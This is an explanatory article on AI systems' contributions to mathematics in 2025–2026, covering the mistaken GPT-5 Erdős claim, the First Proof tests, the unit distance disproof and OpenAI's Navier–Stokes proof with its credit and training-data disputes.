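In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. GPT-5 had found published solutions that the owner of the website that listed the problems didn't know about. The solutions were sound, and the question was whether they were new. At the olympiad that summer, people had argued about how AI models produced their proofs, but nobody doubted that the problems were new to the models. Seven months after the GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI announced a solution to a much more famous problem from the same website, and specialists accepted it. By then, mathematicians had found better ways to record what AI systems contribute and had started setting their own tests.

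### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and offered prizes for some of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. The problems range from minor curiosities to central questions in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website.

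Bloom's label "open" means only that he knows of no paper that solves the problem. In the site's FAQ, he tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem really is unsolved, and to search the literature before trying hard to solve it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems moved from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and some of the solutions were years old. A solution can easily go unnoticed if it appears in a paper that never mentions Erdős.

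### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the episode began. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's site and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to search for more. After thousands of queries, they had found solutions to ten problems and partial solutions to 11 others. For problem 827, they found a later paper correcting an error in Erdős's work.

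An OpenAI researcher reported on X that they had "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". An earlier post in the same thread had described the work as a literature search. The report was true, but "found solutions" can mean either locating existing solutions or working out new ones, and "listed as open" is clear only to people who know how Bloom uses the label.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil had misunderstood the ambiguous phrase in an accurate report, and his own claim was false. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, also spread the news. The Decoder reports that Bubeck used the phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had done.

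Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained what "open" meant (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised.

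Bubeck deleted his post too and said people had misunderstood it. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he knew nobody who believed that explanation. The earlier post about a literature search makes it more plausible than Marcus allowed, but doesn't excuse Weil for calling the problems "previously unsolved".

Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. But GPT-5 had supplied references, and OpenAI's staff had presented the answers as new. Bloom himself thought the searches were useful and impressive enough without exaggeration. Papers in different fields often use different terms for the same idea, which makes old solutions hard to find with an ordinary search engine. Sawhney and Sellke gave their own account of the search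 a month later in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*.

The correction took about a day, far less than in any of the earlier cases, because Bloom could say with authority what his own label meant and nobody had to rerun a test or check a proof. OpenAI could have avoided the episode by asking him first.

### How mathematicians record AI contributions

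Terence Tao started a public web page that records AI contributions to the Erdős problems by type. It has separate categories for proofs that an AI system produced alone, proofs it produced with people, literature searches, and formal proofs. It also records when someone finds an older solution to a problem after an AI proof appeared to be new. According to Scientific American, Tao's page showed by February 2026 that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. Most of that help was literature searching, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

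Even careful people had trouble telling whether a proof was new. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said that, as far as they knew, it was the first open Erdős problem an AI model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

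By 4 January 2026, the pair had a solution to problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto used Aristotle, a program from the startup Harmonic, to produce a formal proof in Lean. Tao accepted the result as a milestone but added qualifications. The AI had worked "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt. The site's users had needed to work out what Erdős meant to ask. People had also found similar results with similar proofs, though none solved the problem itself. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a readable version of the Lean proof, states only that nobody had found an earlier solution "as of the date of this writing".

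Google DeepMind was similarly careful that month. Its researchers ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and reported new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine. Most of these results were therefore the kind that Weil had mistaken for original mathematics. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved nine of 353 open problems. Both teams stated how many problems they had tried, so readers could see how often the systems failed.

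Bloom's site had grown to 1,221 problems by 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved, according to Willems in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. The database recorded a solution in Lean for 318 problems. Five of these were still marked as unresolved, because a Lean proof can enter the records before a person has reviewed it. Willems reports that the resolved share has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first available snapshot, but the counts don't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

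"Open" is ambiguous even in these counts. Some problems have labels such as "falsifiable", meaning that a single counterexample could settle them, or "independent", meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove them. In the forum thread *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, Huschenbeth (2026) asked which of these should count as open. On Willems's October figures, 593 problems were labelled "open", 625 had either that label or one of the two others that Bloom's site colours red, and 645 were unresolved in total.

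Sorting contributions into "AI" and "human" has become harder as people have learned to work with the models. Epoch AI used to credit AI with solving a problem in its collection of open problems only if no human helped, and otherwise credited the humans. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label for solutions that people directed but probably would not have reached without AI.

These labels don't measure importance. In early 2026, the problems that AI systems solved alone tended to have short proofs that used standard methods. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that by August 2026, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

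### First Proof

Published problems also carry a risk of contamination, so in February 2026 eleven mathematicians used *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) to pose ten questions from their current research. They had already solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form, so they could not change them later, and promised to release the key about a week later, on 13 February. They took no funding for the project and agreed not to work for AI companies while they contributed to it.

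The project also reflected distrust of the companies' own tests. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Kolda, one of the eleven, describes mathematicians as "finally calling the industry's bluff" after years of publicity for olympiad scores and similar results.

Keeping the answers secret proved difficult. Martin Hairer, one of the eleven, had forgotten that an archived copy of his website contained a partial proof for his question, and participants soon found it. The organisers had also tried their questions on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand, and those companies keep such conversations for days or weeks even when users opt out of training.

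Judging the answers was even harder, because the organisers had no formal grading scheme and did not grade them. Verdicts depended on specialists volunteering to read them. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, said models produce a confident solution about 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of the proofs in circulation and found most bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct.

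Even answers that looked correct could contain errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two answers that Google's system Aletheia gave to question 7. One was valid, but the other gave a proof with a well-hidden fatal error, then a second proof that relied on the first.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published its attempts just as the deadline passed. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five answers, those to questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct. It had earlier thought its answer to question 2 was probably correct too, but withdrew that assessment after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

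OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and in some cases picked the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training, so a stronger version produced the later answers. OpenAI said its process was "not as clean" as in a proper controlled test. The organisers had asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible, but OpenAI published examples meant to imitate its staff's exchanges with the model. OpenAI's five probable successes are good evidence that an AI model could answer research questions with expert help, but they don't show what the model could do alone.

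Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The organisers drew practical lessons and ran a second round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*.

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | The organisers |
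| Models allowed | Any | Public models only |
| Time | About a week | Up to 24 hours for all ten problems |
| Human help during the test | Not checked | Almost certainly none |
| Judges | Whoever joined the online discussion | About 30 specialists, two or three for each answer |
| Could judges see who had submitted an answer? | Yes | No |

Only four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were academic scaffolds built around public models. The referees knew each system only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger. They graded answers on a scale like a journal's, from "essentially flawless" to "reject", and an answer passed if it needed no more than minor corrections.

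On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems passed. The best single system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. On a problem in probability theory, one system impressed the referees with a correct proof quite unlike the human one. No system made substantial progress on a problem in geometry. In April, ordinary versions of the leading models had solved none of the ten with a 30-minute limit, so more elaborate methods and longer running times helped. They could also be expensive. The whole test cost $117 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $4,799 with a system from the University of California, Los Angeles.

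The referees found a new form of the October problem when three systems solved a geometry question by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the question. Some of the answers followed his arguments almost line by line without citing the paper for them, and even used the same letters to label the diagrams. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a human who submitted such work would be accused of plagiarism.

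*Nature* described First Proof's second batch as the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The batch excluded unreleased models, so it could not show what the leading companies had in development. In the first batch, *Scientific American* notes, the companies' internal efforts had done much better than their public models.

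### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model of this kind had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points, the result that changed many mathematicians' minds.

Suppose you draw nine dots on a sheet of paper and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly one inch apart. A straight line gives eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. The unit distance problem asks how quickly the largest possible number of pairs grows with the number of dots, n. Erdős used a grid with carefully chosen spacing to get about

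n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra exponent, C/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts agreed.

OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, each doubling of the number of dots increases the number of pairs per dot by only about 1%, however many dots there are.

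The model started from an idea in Erdős's own construction. The points of his grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, which form grids in higher dimensions, and then flattened the grids onto the plane. Suppose each step up in dimension multiplies the number of points by at most A, and the average number of partners at distance 1 by at least B, where B is greater than 1. After f steps there are at most A^f points, each with at least B^f partners on average. Since

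B^f = (A^f)^(log B / log A)

the number of partners grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of points, which gives δ = log B / log A. The hard part is finding number systems that keep A and B fixed while the dimension grows. Algebraic number theorists already had the tools for this, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

Sawin gives one reason why people missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. No single system gives a better result than the grid, so nothing suggests trying a whole sequence of systems. Most people were also trying to prove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes the experts who studied the AI's proof could have found a counterexample themselves in a similar time, but they had no reason to look for one.

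### How OpenAI announced it, and whether experts hesitated

This time OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians to verify the proof before announcing it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model had produced the solution about two weeks before the announcement. Sawhney and Sellke, whose literature search had started the October episode, approached Litt about checking the proof. Sawhney had by then joined OpenAI.

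OpenAI published the proof with an abridged record of the model's reasoning and a companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a shorter, human-checked proof and each mathematician's opinion of the result. A month earlier, Bloom, who had corrected Weil, had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show people who had seen AI solve easier ones that not all Erdős problems were trivial.

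There is little sign that the October error made these experts slower to believe the new result. None of the nine mentions Weil's post. Litt wrote that he soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that the argument was short, which made it relatively easy to check. In the press, however, *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reminded readers of the deleted post and added "for real this time" to its headline.

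Gowers did briefly misunderstand the result, in a way rather like the misunderstanding in October. When Bubeck told him about it on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether AI would soon make mathematicians unnecessary, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. Bloom was also less impressed when he learned this, though he still called the result surprising and impressive.

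The remaining objections concerned the conclusions people drew from the proof. *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argued that OpenAI should have tested whether earlier models could find the same proof before presenting the proof as evidence of a more capable model. OpenAI had run its model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't say how many the model failed to solve. Wood similarly argued that one success doesn't show how often an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI did publish how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing power. But no outside expert saw the model's original output, and people had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the proof's presentation.

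Wood also criticised the AI's paper for not citing closely related earlier work, the same fault First Proof's referees would find in June. Hulick (2026) reports in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result raised broader concerns about how mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open to everyone.

Bloom and three others soon built on the result, using related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers. In August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results, including solutions to three Erdős problems, and in September it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Noga Alon of Princeton, who was one of the nine and has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the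 nine, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI. His move is a reason to want proofs checked by people with no prospect of a job at the company, but it casts little doubt on this proof, which anyone with the right training can read.

Lesser-known people who send in proofs have a harder time getting experts' attention. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to check AI output are posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system produced the proof, checked it and wrote it up. "No human has read it," he said, "and no human is going to read it." Price admits that he can't verify the proofs he gets from the models either, but Barreto has helped him find mathematicians willing to check them. One of those proofs, for problem 1196, led to a May 2026 paper by Price, Barreto, Tao and other mathematicians.

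## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing water and air can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved before. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. OpenAI's proof is correct and meets the institute's written conditions, but many experts cared more about a version of the problem that it doesn't cover. Two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's tools on closely related work also wanted to know whether their drafts had helped train the model.

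### The four versions of the problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along. On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure. The term νΔu is friction, which evens out differences in speed and is stronger in a thick fluid like honey. The last term, f, is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Mathematicians call the use of such a force forcing.

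The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it "blows up", meaning that its speed at some point in space grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations fail to model the fluid, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody could tell whether those solutions always stay smooth.

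Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official problem statement, which lets a solver prove any one of four versions. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* sets out all four in Lean.

| Version | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Endless in all directions | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
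| B | A box whose opposite sides join up | None | The same |
| C | Endless in all directions | Allowed, if smooth | For some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | A box whose opposite sides join up | Allowed, if smooth | The same |

OpenAI's system proved C and D. A and B concern fluids with no outside force, so C and D aren't their exact opposites, though people call them a disproof. A and C can both be true. In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and would never move without the force.

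### How a smooth force can cause a blowup

At first sight, forcing makes the problem easy. You could write down any flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and work out the force it needs:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

But the force you get will usually become infinite too, and the official statement excludes such forces. The solver has to find a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel exactly enough to leave a smooth force.

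A much simpler equation, for a single number v that changes with time t, shows how delicate this is:

dv/dt = v² + f

If v = 1/(1 − t), then v becomes infinite at t = 1, but the force f = dv/dt − v² is zero because both terms equal 1/(1 − t)². Adding just 1 to v changes the force to −2/(1 − t) − 1, which is infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, this kind of cancellation has to happen at every point in space. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

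The main idea behind this approach came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most of their colleagues had followed a method that Thomas Hou and Guo Luo introduced in 2013. Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, then proved that the blowup in their simulation was real by accounting for every error in the computation. Their fluid obeyed the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction.

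Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers and built a blowup out of infinitely many layers. As Tao describes the method, each new layer adds small, fast ripples to the existing flow. The slower motion amplifies these ripples exponentially, and they barely affect it. They come to dominate by the time the next layer is added. By 2023 the pair had used layers to construct a solution to a version of the Euler equations that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces was rough, so the method did not meet the conditions for the prize.

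Two groups then overcame this obstacle with the help of AI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two related systems. Tao (2026) called this work exciting and said it built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. Buckmaster posted the results shortly before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its blowup for the full Navier–Stokes equations about 12 hours later.

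### Whether the proof is correct

OpenAI published the proof both as a written paper and in Lean. Since the formal proof passed Lean's checks, people only need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as version C or D. Experts seem satisfied that it does. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who thinks OpenAI solved the less important problem, nevertheless said "the Clay problem is settled" in Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

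The written paper is less secure. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's paper. Hansen also proves that when mathematics is translated from ordinary language into a formal one, settling what an ambiguous text means can be harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Plenty of individual texts are still easy to translate, so Hansen's examples of actual mistranslations, including OpenAI's, matter more here.

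Lean checked a complete argument for the formal statement, so the theorem would stand even if every page of the written paper were wrong. But mathematicians learn from the paper, and if its argument differs from the one Lean checked, they have to verify it themselves before relying on its explanation of the blowup.

### Whether it is the problem people meant

Most experts who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion can produce a blowup, with no outside force. Fefferman similarly told Quanta Magazine that if a fluid in a container blows up, the walls may be responsible, but without walls "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The official problem excludes walls but allows an outside force designed in every detail to produce a blowup.

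On 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the unforced problem. If the force could be switched off shortly before the blowup, the state of the fluid at that moment would be a smooth start for an unforced blowup, and the proof of C would become a disproof of A. But according to Howlett, the mathematicians showed that the blowup disappears if the force is removed, and that the method always needs a contrived force unlike anything in nature. "The most important problem is unsolved," Silvestre concluded.

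There is also a case for the forced version. Córdoba points out that every known fluid is under some outside force, so it makes sense to include one. The force in OpenAI's proof also stays finite and smooth throughout, so the infinite speed isn't built into the force. Version C had been in the official statement for 26 years, and Fefferman, who put it there, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

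Córdoba's argument would be stronger if the force resembled gravity or a propeller. As it is, the critics have the better case about which version matters more, but their complaint is about how the prize problem was worded in 2000, and is no reason to say that OpenAI failed to solve it. OpenAI said in its announcement that its solution used a force, though readers who saw only a headline about the Navier–Stokes problem could easily have missed this.

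### How OpenAI's agents found it

OpenAI says it had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. Noam Brown, who had also worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, said they "didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

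The system consisted of agents, copies of the model that worked in groups, sent one another messages, ran code and read from a stored copy of the internet. By OpenAI's account, the work went as follows:

1. Staff gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B and others C or D.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem and found a blowup for the Euler equations, without any outside force.
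3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler proof.
4. Staff used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 agents had the proof.
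6. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion that the agents produced across all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the solution in the millions of dollars. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

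The BBC reported in its headline that OpenAI had cracked the problem "in 88 hours". Like AlphaZero's four hours of training, this figure doesn't reflect how much hardware was used. If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have used about 100 years of machine time. The actual total is lower because the effort started with far fewer agents, but no human team could do anything comparable in four days.

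OpenAI disclosed much more about these conditions than it had about its olympiad result, including the number of agents, the running time, the amount of output and the role of its staff. According to OpenAI, the staff chose the problems, decided which one deserved more computing and spread good ideas between groups, but did not supply mathematical ideas. OpenAI also said that it had tried every open Millennium problem. It announced a solution to only one, which matters when judging the model's general ability.

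### Buckmaster's account

Buckmaster published a statement with his and Alpöge's results. He described the collaboration as purely personal, with no official involvement by New York University or Anthropic. They had worked on the problem for most of a year, making slow progress until August. They had used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had put all their drafts into Codex.

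This table combines the dates that each side has given.

| Date | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the Euler blowup with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training the new model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | The mathematician asks for details and offers computing power |
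| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Finishes the Lean check and proposes a joint release |
| 7 September | Post their results and the statement | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof |

The two sides agree that rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says it realised only later whom the rumours concerned. After completing its own proof, it contacted the pair, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. It then learned that they had solved the Euler problem with a force. OpenAI has publicly recognised their priority on that result.

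OpenAI's published account leaves out the emails of 3 September, two days before the agents finished. Buckmaster wrote that day because he had heard a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major problem and assumed it was about him. He said that he and Alpöge had work "in this area" that they were confident in and would soon post, but he did not name the problem or describe the method. Buckmaster quotes the reply as saying that details would help "to avoid competing here". OpenAI therefore had a reason to connect the rumour with Buckmaster before it had a proof, though the email alone would not have been enough for anyone to find a proof.

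Buckmaster also says that OpenAI's description of its work changed during the calls on 6 September. He first heard that the model had simply been given the problem statement, and later that a whole team had been involved, had started with the unforced problem and had used an enormous amount of computing. The account OpenAI published two days later mentions the team's role and the computing, but it differs from Buckmaster's on one important point. OpenAI says it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups.

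Buckmaster took the word "forced" as a warning sign. He wrote that hardly anyone else was trying to solve the problem with a smooth force, and that a model would not arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI turned to forcing only after learning of the pair's work.

The similarities between OpenAI's work and Buckmaster's could have an innocent explanation. Versions C and D are two of the four versions in the official problem statement, so a team that tries every version will try them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. A similar approach is therefore weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI had seen Buckmaster's work. But OpenAI holds the record of which groups received which instructions, and when. It says it offered to show Buckmaster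 and Alpöge all its prompts.

### Whether their drafts helped to train the model

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff answered that the model had not searched through users' data. Buckmaster said they did not answer a second question about training. He also said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his and Alpöge's data and was not accusing it of doing so.

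OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. De-identified data has had names and other identifying details removed.

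A draft with the mathematician's name removed still contains the mathematics, so a model trained on it could pick up a useful technique without anyone at OpenAI reading it. The denial and the concession are therefore consistent. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) records that Buckmaster drew attention on Mastodon to OpenAI's sentence about training the model since 28 August. By that date, his and Alpöge's main results were almost two weeks old. Their drafts could have reached the new model, but the dates don't show that they did.

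OpenAI's best evidence against this is mathematical. The company says that the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result is a different theorem because it needs no outside force. A model that had merely absorbed the pair's drafts would not have got an unforced Euler blowup from them. However, this is weaker evidence about the Navier–Stokes proof. According to eChai, Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged at a briefing that its method was similar to the pair's. The methods could be similar because both draw on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, or because OpenAI's model had absorbed the drafts. Only OpenAI can examine its training data, and it has not published anything that would settle the matter.

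According to Axios, the wider worry is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI's concession gives them reason to be cautious even if the drafts played no part in this proof. FrontierMath contributors had a similar problem in early 2025, when they had to rely on OpenAI's promise not to train on their questions. Epoch AI could withhold some of those problems, but a mathematician who uses Codex to write a proof has to enter the proof into it.

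### The talks about authorship

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers on 6 September. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write the paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. By his account, Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author and complained that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster turned down both offers.

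Buckmaster then said he would go public if OpenAI released its result in this way. According to Buckmaster, the other man replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" When Buckmaster asked what that meant, the man said that if Buckmaster didn't want him to be nice, "then I don't have to be nice".

Bubeck gave a different account on 8 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work, and apologised for one remark. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him within the hour. Bubeck and Buckmaster may partly be talking about different things, because Buckmaster complained about who would sign a paper on OpenAI's proof. There is no public recording of the calls, so outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate.

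OpenAI's own paper ended up with a single listed author, "OPENAI". *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this hides who came up with the strategy and what the staff and the agents each contributed. The first version of OpenAI's paper failed to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Riehl (2026) used an internet archive to show that OpenAI replaced it on the day of the announcement with a version that was one page longer and cited them. In May, Melanie Matchett Wood had criticised OpenAI's unit distance paper for the same kind of omission.

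Credit for the underlying idea is the least disputed part of the affair. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice for him and Córdoba to finish the work themselves, but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

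On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Its website listed more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

The medallists argued in their declaration that AI companies race to solve famous problems, whereas mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand mathematics and pass that understanding on. Solving problems, they wrote, is "only a tool and proxy" for this goal. They warned that AI systems that produce true-or-false verdicts faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also raised concerns about plagiarism, missing credit, rushed announcements and proofs that appear faster than people can check them.

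Timothy Gowers, who had praised the unit distance proof highly, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who value understanding mainly as a means of solving problems to those who value problems mainly as a means to understanding. He counts himself among the first group, and thought the letter came close to telling them that their attitude was wrong. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, and worried that the argument over AI would split mathematicians into hostile camps. He also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free and early access to some models but has never paid him.

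In a reply that Proofs and Prompts republished, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, and that they routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. His main example was the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one person to absorb fully. He also compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now done with a satellite receiver.

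The classification only partly supports Nguyen's argument. No one person knows all of it, but people wrote every part, and each part had at least one author who understood it. Lean could accept OpenAI's formal proof without anyone understanding any part of it. Nguyen's claim that mathematicians can study such a proof afterwards is better supported, since the three who ruled out an unforced version of OpenAI's method had learned something important from the proof within nine days.

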